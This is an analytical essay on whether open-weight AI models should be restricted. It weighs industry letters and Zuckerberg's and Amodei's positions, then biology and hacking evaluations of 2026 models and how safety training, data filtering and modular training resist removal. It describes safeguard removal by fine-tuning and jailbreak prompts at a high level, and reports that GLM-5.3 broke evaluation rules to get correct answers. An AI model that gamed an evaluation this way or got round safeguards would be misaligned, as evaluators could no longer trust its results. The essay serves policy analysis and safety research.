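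In spring 2026, Chavez saw signs that Alibaba was taking a more closed approach to Qwen, but in July Alibaba promised to open one of its largest Qwen models. Meta made a similar promise a few weeks later. Together, these decisions suggest that a closed release is often reversible, though their timing doesn't prove that competition caused any of them.

As more companies close their models, those that still release theirs stand to gain more users. Government projects that can no longer count on new Llama models could turn to Google's Gemma, Mistral or Qwen, or train their own. Qwen gained about one such project per quarter in 2025. Lambert finds that Western open models attract far more users than Chinese ones of similar size and performance, so an American company can win a large audience without publishing its best model.

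OpenAI and Meta have gone back to releasing open-weight models, but only ones weaker than their best. This supports the prediction that leading companies will keep their strongest models closed, but not the prediction that open release will end. Moonshot and Zhipu still release the weights of their flagship models, perhaps because they are behind the leading companies.

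## The case against restricting open weights

Opponents of restriction argue that open-weight models make AI cheaper, safer and harder for a few companies to dominate. Their best-known statements are a July 2026 open letter from technology companies and an essay Mark Zuckerberg published that August. The letter is mostly about businesses and their customers, while Zuckerberg writes more about the power of individuals over institutions.

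### The July letter

The companies published their letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), on 24 July, eight days after Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, says in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (2026) that he co-wrote it. Willison credits Microsoft with shepherding it in *Open letters about AI development* (2026).

Much of the letter is about cost and competition. A start-up or university can build on an open model without training its own or paying a closed developer's prices for every task. Many companies can host and adapt the same model, so competition extends beyond model developers to chipmakers, cloud providers and software companies. Customers also gain control, because they can keep their data on their own machines and move the model to another host.

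Customers without that control can lose access to the models they rely on. In June, US export controls forced Anthropic's closed models Fable and Mythos offline for nearly three weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*. Businesses that relied on them had to find a substitute, while a business running downloaded weights could have carried on. Three providers account for about 88% of American enterprises' use of AI through APIs, according to the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026), so a similar interruption could affect many companies at once. That figure leaves out companies that run models themselves, and it comes from an article by an employee of Reflection, which develops open models.

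Alex Gladstein, who works with the Human Rights Foundation, applies the argument about control to dissidents in *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* (2026). The developer of a closed model can read an activist's questions, which a government can demand or a spy can steal. An activist who runs a model on her own laptop avoids this danger. Gladstein admits that models small enough for a phone are still too weak to run the agents activists need. The same privacy would protect criminals, and it is hard to deny it to them while keeping it for activists.

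On safety, the signatories concede that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and that altered versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they argue that closed models are also dangerous, because attackers can breach them and outsiders can't detect some of their failures. Independent researchers can examine an open model, find its weaknesses and develop safeguards. The signatories add that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need comparable models to detect and simulate attacks.

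The signatories ask the government to give start-ups and researchers more computing power, pay for shared datasets and evaluation tools, and avoid "premature restrictions". They also want it to distinguish ordinary distillation from unlawful copying, which they would address with narrower laws and contracts.

The letter does not mention China, although officials were mainly considering limits on Chinese models at the time. Its arguments about price and control apply to Kimi K3 as much as to an American model. Its argument about American leadership does not, and someone could accept that argument and still want to keep Chinese models out.

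### Who signed, and what they gain

The letter had 25 signatories when it came out, including Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Mistral, Hugging Face and Palantir. PPC Land reported 77 a few days later, and Willison counted 235 by 2 August. A later copy, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), lists 273.

Google and OpenAI signed the open-weights letter over the first weekend, leaving Anthropic as the only frontier laboratory that had declined, according to Axios. State of AI's *Everyone Signed the Open-Weights Letter Except Anthropic* (2026) points out that Amazon, Anthropic's largest investor, also signed. Apple, Oracle and Salesforce are missing from the list too, but that doesn't necessarily mean they oppose the letter.

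Many signatories make or save money when good models are free. Fireworks AI, Together AI and Baseten sell access to open models, Mistral and Reflection develop them, and DoorDash uses Chinese ones. Nvidia sells the chips, and in September it agreed to buy Hugging Face, the main site for downloading weights, for $12.93 billion. Huang promised that the site would stay open to every model builder and would not require Nvidia's chips. If the purchase goes through, any American order to remove weights from the site would go to Nvidia.

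Google's and OpenAI's signatures are harder to explain this way, because both companies earn most of their AI revenue from closed models. But both have published smaller open models, and signing committed them to very little. The range of signatories is better evidence that restrictions would be costly for American businesses than that open models are safe.

### Zuckerberg's balance of power

In *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg describes "balance of power as the foundation of safety". He starts from the claim that people disagree about what makes a good life and that no expert can settle the question for them. Whoever directs superintelligence will have enormous power, he argues, so if only a few institutions direct it, everyone else must trust them to be kind. He thinks history gives little reason for such trust, so he would give everybody the ability to direct superintelligence.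 Most other laboratories build AI for companies and governments, he writes in a passage quoted in Chan (2026), *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI*, and their success would favour institutions over individuals.

On this view, the misuse argument is itself dangerous because it gives a few companies and governments a reason to keep the strongest AI for themselves. Zuckerberg calls the idea that only an extreme concentration of power can make AI safe "inherently problematic".

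However, much of what he promises would not reduce Meta's power. He describes personal agents, free versions for billions of people and an auction for extra computing, all of which Meta could provide as services it controls. Open weights would reduce its power more, since people could keep using them against Meta's wishes, but Meta has kept its strongest models closed. Open weights also don't change who has the chips. The United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputing performance and China about 15%, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026).

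Critics also noticed that Zuckerberg's manifesto leaves out advertising, which pays for Meta's AI. PPC Land counted 23 uses of "balance of power" and none of "advertising". But people with no stake in Meta share his view of openness. Fight for the Future (2026), a campaign group that has worked to destroy Meta's business model, called the manifesto self-serving but agreed with him about open source and the dangers of centralisation.

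A balance of power works best against governments and large companies, which other people can watch and resist. It offers less protection against one person releasing a virus. Millions of people with the same model could not deter an attacker they had not identified, and they would still need a vaccine.

### Amodei's two objections

In a reply published by Anthropic, Dario Amodei agreed that open weights widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition, at least for some uses. But he disputed two of the letter's claims about safety.

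One of the signatories' arguments is that openness makes safeguards easier to develop, as it helped programmers to secure open-source software. But users install a fix for a flaw in Linux because it protects them, whereas a safeguard against misuse protects other people, so a criminal has no reason to install it and can keep running the old version. Research on open models could still produce better safeguards, which closed developers could use too, so the argument is stronger for inventing safeguards than for keeping them in place.

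The other claim is that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. The signatories give the example of cybersecurity, where a defender can use a model to find and repair a flaw before anyone exploits it. Amodei gives biology as a counterexample, because he expects attackers there to move much faster than defenders. He cites Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop Covid-19 vaccines, to show that defence is slow even in the best case.

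Both could be right, because openness may favour defenders in one field and attackers in another. A model that is good at finding software flaws and poor at virology would then be a better candidate for release than one with the opposite strengths. The signatories' argument also depends on defenders being unable to use closed models. A large bank can usually buy access to one, but a small charity may not be able to afford it, and a foreign ministry may not want to send details of its network to an American company.

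### Where restricted users would go

Another argument against restriction is that users would move to models that are harder to supervise. Gomes thinks this is likely if a government severely restricts access without offering an alternative. Some people would use AI through unapproved channels, while others would depend more on foreign cloud companies or turn to providers outside Western regulation. Authorities would then see less of what people do with AI, and the risk might barely fall.

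Gomes cites some evidence of evasion. American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. In a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders in 2025, 69% suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. Both suggest that people evade rules when they badly want the technology. But neither involves a restriction on open weights, and the survey doesn't compare use before and after a ban.

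The argument also combines two effects that can move in opposite directions: dependence on Chinese technology and unsupervised use. Suppose the US government stopped American developers from publishing weights, and 1,000 companies later had to replace an outdated American open model. If 600 bought access to an American closed model, 300 downloaded a Chinese open one and 100 went without, 300 more companies would depend on Chinese technology, but the number running a model beyond its developer's supervision would fall from 1,000 to 300. Criminals would be the most likely to choose the Chinese model, because a closed service might detect them. The restriction could therefore reduce unsupervised use overall but do little to stop the criminals it was aimed at.

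Opponents of restrictions often cite what happened after Washington blocked Anthropic's models in June. Lawfare reports that Zhipu released GLM-5.2 the next day and advertised it as free of borders. A day later, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on Qwen. The Japanese laboratory Sakana promised "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". R Street's *Model Panic* reports that switching was also fairly easy, because GLM-5.2 came within one percentage point of leading American models at about a fifth of the price.

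Lawfare describes all three announcements as responses to American policy. That policy may explain the marketing and perhaps the timing, but a model like GLM-5.2 can't be trained in a day. The announcements also came from suppliers and don't show how many customers switched. Saif Khan, a technology policy expert quoted in Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026), predicted only that much of the world would prefer Chinese open models "at least on the margin".

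Usage data are also inconclusive. Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face over the past year, according to Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory*. A yearly share can't show whether downloads changed in June, and a download doesn't mean that a company used the model. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) had already described widespread adoption of Chinese open models in December 2025, six months before the block. Monthly figures for actual use by country would be much more informative.

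The June block was also a restriction on closed models. It gave customers a reason to distrust services that Washington could switch off, which supports the case for having open models available. It is weaker evidence of what customers would do if Washington restricted open models.

The general point about competition with China is more persuasive. Just Security argues that stopping American open releases probably would not slow Chinese progress but would redirect users towards Chinese models. This seems likely, since Chinese developers already publish most of the strongest open models. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) concludes that the United States should make safer open models a national priority.

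But the same concern can support restrictions on Chinese models. CNAS (2026) argues that their spread among American companies is displacing American open developers. Someone who accepts both claims might let American developers publish freely and try to limit the use of Chinese models in the United States.

### Countries that cannot train their own models

Most countries must choose between adapting someone else's open model and renting a closed one. Gomes counts only 39 countries that host public cloud regions, which are groups of data centres that rent out computing, and 30 of those countries offer the graphics chips commonly used for AI. The United States and China together have 49 regions with such chips, nearly as many as the 52 in the rest of the world.

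A government without many of these chips can still download a small open model and run it on ordinary servers. It can adapt the model to its own language and laws and keep its citizens' data at home. With a closed model, it would have to send data to a foreign provider and risk the provider or the provider's government cutting it off. That dependence remains even though the cost of matching GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024.

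Free weights can create another kind of dependence. Lawfare compares Chinese open models with the subsidised telecoms equipment China supplied to poorer countries. Ethiopia came to depend on its network, and needed years and a second Chinese supplier to regain its position. Downloaded weights are easier to move than telephone equipment, but a country may still struggle to switch suppliers if its chips, cloud services and engineers all come from the first one.

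China could also stop publishing open weights. In July, CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) predicted that China would find it increasingly hard to reconcile openness with security. After Beijing proposed export controls in October, Vivek Chilukuri's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, also from CNAS, considered the consequences for other countries and described the proposal as a potential shift in China's long embrace of open weights. If the controls took effect, a country that had built its public services on Qwen might get no new versions.

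That possibility strengthens the case for American and European open models, because a country with several suppliers can replace one that withdraws. The possibility is a weaker objection to restricting only the most dangerous models. Such a restriction would matter little to a tax office or school system, but it would matter more in fields such as cyber defence, where a government might need the best model available.

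### Opposing a ban and opposing tests

Amodei and the letter's signatories agree that the government should not ban open weights as a category. They differ more over whether it should test capable models before release, and the letter leaves room for several views. The letter supports rigorous evaluation and "protections tied to real and demonstrated harms". A company could read this to mean that a worrying test result is enough to stop a release, or that someone must suffer harm first. Waiting for harm would be too late, because nobody can recall weights once they are released.

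OpenAI signed the letter opposing a blanket ban on open weights but also wants tighter controls on the most capable systems, according to The Next Web (2026). Zuckerberg goes further, telling an interviewer that even a 30- or 60-day government review would mean losing "quite a meaningful amount of time" in such a fast-moving field, Quartz (2026) reports. He objects to the delay rather than to testing, and would have Meta's independent directors approve the company's safety criteria. He also wants the government to ease restrictions on training data, which he says put American open models at a disadvantage, according to WDEZ.

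Nvidia campaigned against restrictions on Chinese open models before the White House left open models out of its August review. That shows it firmly opposes a ban, but not that it would oppose every test. The letter doesn't show what most of the other signatories think of mandatory testing.

Opinion also varies within the companies. Willison notes that 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed a separate letter asking the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development. Their employers could support both letters without contradiction, because slowing the development of frontier models doesn't require restricting the release of less advanced models' weights.

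Amodei thought mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models was "close to a consensus", and cited recent industry proposals that would treat open and closed models alike. But Zuckerberg objected to a much milder, voluntary review, which suggests that a consensus is not close.

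## How much a published model adds to misuse

People who disagree about testing open models often disagree about how dangerous those models are. The misuse argument holds only if a published model gives attackers substantial help, and more than they could get elsewhere. Testers can measure this fairly directly for hacking by running a model against a simulated network and counting its successes. Measuring it for biology is much harder, because a realistic test takes a laboratory and weeks of people's time.

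### A laboratory trial with novices

Hong and colleagues ran such a test in the summer of 2025 and published it in February 2026 as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that together resemble making a virus. They randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Four people in the AI group finished the core tasks, compared with five in the other group, so AI made no significant difference.

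AI may still have helped with individual steps. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, and 69% of its members succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the others. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range runs from 0.74 to 2.6, so AI could have slightly reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it.

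So few people finished the core tasks that the trial could have detected only a very large effect on the share who finished. If AI really doubled that share, from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial of this size would detect the difference only about three times in ten, by a standard calculation. AI would have to raise the share to about 22% for the trial to detect the difference eight times in ten.

The trial tested novices with the leading models of mid-2025. Open models usually match the best closed ones after several months, so the result is probably a fair guide to the open models of late 2025 and early 2026. It is a poorer guide to later ones. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that models now outperform PhD-level experts at answering open-ended questions in biology and chemistry, writing laboratory protocols and working out why an experiment failed. But models already did well on written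 biology tests in mid-2025, and that did not help more novices complete the core tasks. Much laboratory work depends on manual skill that a chatbot can't easily teach.

A null result for novices doesn't show how much AI would help trained biologists, who already have that skill. In February 2026, Anthropic said it could not confidently rule out its closed model Opus 4.6 helping "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction, as Zhang notes. That uncertainty reflects the limits of the tests as well as the strength of the model.

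### OpenAI's retraining of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to estimate how dangerous someone could make the model by retraining it (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). They trained the larger version, gpt-oss-120b, to stop refusing harmful requests. They then trained it to solve problems relevant to creating a biological threat, using a web browser, and separately to solve hacking puzzles.

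The retrained model did worse in both fields than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" capability level. It did slightly better than other open models on some biology tests. Wallace and colleagues concluded that publishing gpt-oss might add a little to the biological abilities of open models but would not substantially advance them.

According to Zhang, gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's closed model on a test of practical know-how and troubleshooting in biology. DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Moonshot's Kimi K2, both already public, scored about the same, and the best models came within five points of the estimated score for human experts.

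The comparison with o3 is reassuring only if o3 was well below a dangerous level. In July 2025 OpenAI began treating another closed product, ChatGPT agent, as "High" in biology as a precaution, so it thought its models were near that threshold. The comparison with R1-0528 and Kimi K2 is better evidence about marginal risk, because anyone unable to get gpt-oss could have downloaded one of those instead. Together the results made a reasonable case for publishing gpt-oss in August 2025, but they can't justify publishing a much stronger model now.

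### Biology tests of 2026 models

The nonprofit SaferAI tested Zhipu's GLM-5.2, published in June 2026, on biology and hacking. It found that the model was only a few months behind OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 in both fields, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. GLM-5.2 refused none of the dual-use biology tasks. Meta's tests of Muse Spark had a similar result, with one of the three open models used for comparison scoring higher than Muse Spark on biological threats.

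These results show that open models have largely caught up at answering biology questions. They don't measure how many more people could carry out an attack, which the first premise of the misuse argument is about. Repeating Hong and colleagues' trial with a retrained copy of a 2026 open model would reveal more than another written test, particularly if the new trial also included trained biologists.

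Officials needn't treat "no significant difference" as "no risk" while they wait. Suppose, for illustration, that publishing a model raises the yearly chance of an attack that kills a million people from one in 10,000 to two in 10,000. That would add 100 expected deaths a year, but no trial with 153 people could detect such a small change in probability. But someone could use the same arithmetic to object to a biology textbook, so a restriction needs some evidence that the model gives unusual help.

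### Kimi K3 against a simulated company

The evidence on hacking is more extensive and changes faster. Two government bodies, UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), released a joint assessment of Moonshot's Kimi K3 on 23 July 2026, four days before the company published the model's weights. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two tests.

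For the first test, the institutes used ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. The model receives a known flaw and tries to turn it into a working attack, with partial credit for intermediate steps. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, the strongest open model at hacking in June. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that the top American models averaged 76.2%. Kimi K3 never ran its own code on the target, the most serious outcome, while the best models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

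In the second test, the model attacked "The Last Ones", a simulated corporate network with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, and a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it.

| Model | Average steps completed, out of 32 |
|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 |
| Most capable American models | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated network attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models completed it in six and seven. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself once someone had given it initial access. Real networks are harder to attack than the simulation, which had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

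The institutes disabled the American models' system-level safeguards to measure their full ability. They didn't need to do this for Kimi K3 because its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

### GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro

Kimi K3's weakness at turning flaws into attacks was reassuring, but about three weeks later, on 14 August, Zhipu announced GLM-5.3, a model it had trained specifically in security work. The company said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

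In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks without human help. They work for Anthropic, which sells competing models, but Japan's government AI safety institute also reported a large advance. On 30 October it said GLM-5.3 was more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

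Scores like these can overstate a model's ability if testers don't check how it reached its answers. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security company Irregular found GLM-5.3 could carry out some multistage attacks, but that the model broke the rules to get correct answers in a separate evaluation.

AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot filtered the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro and removed cyber-related material from the practice environments in which the model learned by trial and error. These measures raised the model's failure rate on Moonshot's own hacking test from 9.5% to 19%, but that would make little difference to an attacker who can try again.

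On 8 December the British institute published its own results for the filtered model, in AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Mythos 5 is the June 2026 version of Anthropic's restricted model. The institute used three new simulated networks with stronger security than before. Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, gives the results:

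| Simulated network | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Doing Life, a small corporate network | Completed in 3 of 10 attempts | Completed in 2 of 10 attempts |
| A harder version of Doing Life | Completed once | Came close |
| Zero Energy, the hardest | Not completed | Not completed |

The results show that Kimi, a freely downloadable model, is now in the same class as one that Anthropic restricts access to. Kimi succeeded in three of ten attempts and Anthropic's model in two, but this difference doesn't show that Kimi is better. A model that succeeds 20% of the time would get three or more successes in about a third of such tests. Each successful attack cost about $42 to run. Kimi refused none of the tasks, and the testers did not have to modify it, so someone who retrained it for hacking might do better.

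These networks also had no human defenders. AISI does not claim that either model could break into a well-defended organisation. But many hospitals, schools and small firms are not well defended, so the first premise of the misuse argument is now fairly strong for hacking.

### Attacks that have used open models

Criminals and spies have begun to use open models, though there is little public evidence of it. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team described malware that it linked, with moderate confidence, to the Russian military hacking group APT28. The malware used Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder to write commands for stealing information. In August the security company ESET reported finding PromptLock, ransomware that used a small version of gpt-oss, but it turned out to be a research prototype from New York University. The attacker behind the breaches at South Korean banks in autumn 2026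 reportedly used a DeepSeek model.

The harm is better established outside hacking. Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. These models are far behind the frontier, so a rule covering only the most capable models would not apply to them.

Attackers use closed models too. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude in attacks on about 30 organisations. Anthropic noticed the activity and banned the accounts, which it could not have done if the group had been running downloaded weights. Because developers can't monitor downloaded weights, known cases probably understate the misuse of open models. The Ukrainian malware is a partial exception, because it reached Qwen through Hugging Face's servers and Hugging Face could have cut it off.

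Open models also help defenders. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 in its defense. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. The Next Web reports that Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated, because a hospital can't change tactics in a week as a ransomware gang can. Both have a point, since a company that maintains widely used software can protect many people with one fix, but only after they install it.

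### How many months open models trail

Researchers measure the gap by finding the earliest closed model that performed as well as a new open one, then counting the months between the two releases. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap for hacking at four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten for models released between January and September 2025. On 70 short tasks, the open model GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier, while on long attacks on simulated networks it matched Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier.

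Other estimates are similar. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, compares GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models using an index from the research group Epoch AI. The American institute CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the US frontier in overall ability, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

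| Estimate | Open model | Ability | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, for 2025 | Models released January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6–10 |
| Digital Watch, reporting CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Overall | About 8 |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Hacking | 4–7 |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6–7 |
| AISI, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Hacking | About 4, or 5 until the weights came out |
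| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Overall | About 3 |

The last figure for hacking is calculated from the release dates of Mythos 5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro. AISI says the gap has stayed roughly the same since July. Open models are becoming more dangerous even with a steady gap, because the closed models they follow keep improving. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra have completed Zero Energy, a network that neither Kimi nor Mythos completed. According to Martin, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects that at some point in 2027 open models will match the best closed models of late 2026.

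Price matters too, because a cheaper model lets an attacker make more attempts. AISI estimates that a full-length run on "The Last Ones" cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could run the DeepSeek model about 70 times for the price of one run with Opus 4.5. But more attempts wouldn't help if the model always got stuck at the same step, and DeepSeek's model did not get as far as GLM-5.2.

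### Why the gap matters for both attack and defence

The marginal risk of a new open model depends on what attackers could already use. When closed models are ahead of open ones, attackers who can get past a closed model's safeguards, for example with stolen accounts or clever prompts, already have something better, so the release adds little for them. It adds much more for people whom those safeguards would have stopped.

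The gap also gives defenders time to prepare. Before releasing a hacking-capable model widely, a closed developer can offer it to organisations that maintain important software. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview in April 2026, and its partners found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. If they repair a flaw before an equally capable open model arrives, that model's users can't exploit it.

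Suppose defenders repair 10% of the remaining exploitable flaws each month, starting when the closed model becomes available to them. After *g* months, the share still open to attack is 0.9 to the power of *g*:

- after 4 months: 0.9⁴ ≈ 66%
- after 7 months: 0.9⁷ ≈ 48%
- after 10 months: 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%

On these invented numbers, shrinking the gap from ten months to four would leave attackers with nearly twice as many flaws. The marginal risk of the open release would rise even though the model was no more capable. Zhipu's two-week delay would have reduced the remaining flaws by only about 5%.

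The calculation applies better to hacking than to biology, where defence is much slower. A gap long enough to help software companies could be almost useless to a health ministry.

### How small increases add up

Estimates of marginal risk can mislead regulators who compare each model only with the one before. If each release raises expected harm by 5%, expected harm will be 63% higher after ten releases and more than double its original level after fifteen.

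Something similar happened with hacking in 2026. Kimi K3 scored eight points above GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench, a difference that a reviewer might have accepted. GLM-5.3 followed within weeks and Kimi K3.1 Pro within months. Compared with the DeepSeek model that was already public, Kimi K3.1 Pro added almost nothing. Yet the best open model in June completed 11 steps of an attack on average, and the best one in November matched a closed model that Anthropic would not release freely.

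A fixed baseline would limit the total harm from a series of small increases. If a regulator allowed expected harm to rise by at most 20% above its level on a given date, three successive increases of 5% would pass (1.05³ ≈ 1.16), but a fourth would not (1.05⁴ ≈ 1.22). But once developers in other countries had used up the allowance, a domestic developer would have to withhold even a model that added almost nothing to expected harm.

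Simultaneous releases cause another problem for judging models by marginal risk. Suppose two companies plan to publish equally dangerous models in the same week. Either can truthfully say that its release adds nothing, because the other model will be available anyway. If both accept this reasoning, both models are published, even though the companies could have agreed to publish neither. Marginal risk is therefore a better guide for one developer acting alone than for governments that can coordinate several developers.

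Finally, nobody can measure expected harm as precisely as these examples suggest. A model that gains eight points on a benchmark doesn't necessarily cause 8% more harm. The gain might be trivial, or it might let attackers complete the one step that had stopped them before. Zhang also warns that comparisons of marginal risk need a shared baseline, which is often hard to establish. A developer can make almost any release look safe by comparing it with the most dangerous existing model, and a critic can make almost any release look dangerous by comparing it with a world without AI.

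### Safety training and how easily it comes off

The second premise of the misuse argument is that anyone with the weights can remove the safeguards. This is truer for some safety methods than others, because they differ greatly in tamper resistance, the ability of safeguards to survive when someone retrains or edits the weights.

Safety training is the usual safeguard. The developer shows the model harmful requests and rewards it for declining them. This changes what the model does with its knowledge but mostly leaves the knowledge in place, so a little more training can reverse it. Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that fine-tuning on ten examples, for less than 20 cents, undid the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that OpenAI let customers fine-tune. Even fine-tuning for harmless purposes can accidentally weaken refusals. Casper and colleagues report that thousands of open text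 models with deliberately disabled safeguards are now available.

Attackers often don't need to retrain a published model to get past its safeguards. Fasano and colleagues bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques, none of which worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. The Next Web reports that the nonprofit FAR.AI found hundreds of general-purpose prompts that bypass safeguards on two closed models, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. However, xAI and Google can block such prompts once they know about them.

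Refusals that are harder to get around would make casual misuse less common. But CAISI, which tested GLM-5.2's resistance to hostile prompts, noted that users who host an open model themselves can circumvent its safeguards no matter how well it performs on such tests.

### Filtering the training data

A developer can instead remove dangerous material before training. An attacker then has to teach the model the subject rather than just get it to answer. O'Brien and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by training models with 6.9 billion parameters on text filtered to remove material relevant to biological weapons. The models still did poorly on those subjects after 10,000 further training steps on 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtering withstood more than ten times as much of this further training as protections that developers add after the main training. It didn't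 noticeably reduce the models' performance on other subjects.

O'Brien and colleagues' filter also used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model, although it threw out many harmless documents too, as Casper and colleagues point out. The attempt to put the knowledge back took about 6 × (6.9 × 10⁹) × (3 × 10⁸) ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations by the usual formula, which one modern AI chip could do within a day. The computing required would therefore not be enough to stop a serious attacker. Most of the protection comes from the difficulty of assembling enough of the right text, though a well-funded group of experts might manage it.

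Casper and colleagues report that a version of filtering that OpenAI applied to gpt-oss was ineffective. They conclude that filtering works best when a developer removes an entire field of science or engineering, and less well for narrow topics or for general habits such as refusing harmful requests. Filtering also can't stop a model from using information that someone puts in the prompt or that the model finds online, a weakness O'Brien and colleagues saw in their own models.

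Hacking is a particularly hard case because the ability to attack software overlaps with the ability to write and repair it. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, had been filtered but still matched Mythos 5 at hacking before anyone retrained it. To make a model harmless in this field, a developer might have to make it much less useful to programmers, and few would do so voluntarily.

### Modular training

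Modular training aims to avoid that trade-off. The developer sets aside some of the weights for a dangerous subject, and only those weights change when the model trains on data about that subject. After training, the developer can delete those weights and publish the safer model that remains, while keeping the stronger full version for vetted customers, without a second training run.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues tested a version of this in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) by removing knowledge of biology from a small model trained on Wikipedia. Restoring that knowledge took seven times as many fine-tuning steps as for a model protected by unlearning, a method that tries to erase knowledge after training. Modular training also worked better than filtering when some documents had the wrong labels. A filter lets a mislabelled document into the training data, but a modular model may still store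 much of the document's content in the weights set aside for deletion.

The result is promising but doesn't justify publishing a dangerous model, because seven times a small number may still be small. Wikipedia articles on biology are also much easier to separate from other text than attack code is from ordinary programming. The method would be more convincing if it worked on a model of Kimi's size and skilled attackers with plenty of time failed to restore what the developer had removed. Casper and colleagues expect that enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard, and that developers can only hope to make this burdensome.

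### Findings that would justify a restriction

The most important test result, whoever runs the tests, is how much a retrained copy of the model would help a realistic attacker. If the copy adds little beyond a reasonable fixed baseline, the risk of misuse doesn't justify restricting the model, even if anyone can remove its safeguards. The gpt-oss results came close to this standard in August 2025.

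Conditional release makes sense when a retrained copy would give attackers substantial new help but delaying or changing the model would prevent much of the harm. The hacking results for GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro fit this description. The developer of the first open model to reach a new level of hacking ability could reasonably give software maintainers, hospitals and banks access some months before publishing the weights. The delay should depend on how quickly they repair flaws, and two weeks is probably too short. A developer could also publish a filtered or modular version immediately if expert attackers had tried to restore the missing ability and failed.

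The clearest grounds for withholding a model's weights altogether would be a trial in which a retrained copy enabled many more novices, or a small team of ordinary biologists, to complete the steps towards a weapon capable of mass casualties. If the developer also could not remove that ability in a way that survived retraining, it should keep the weights private. Delaying release by a few months would not help much, because defences could take years. The trial by Hong and colleagues, the gpt-oss experiment and SaferAI's tests of GLM-5.2 don't establish that any open model gives this much help, though they also don't rule it out for the strongest models of late 2026.

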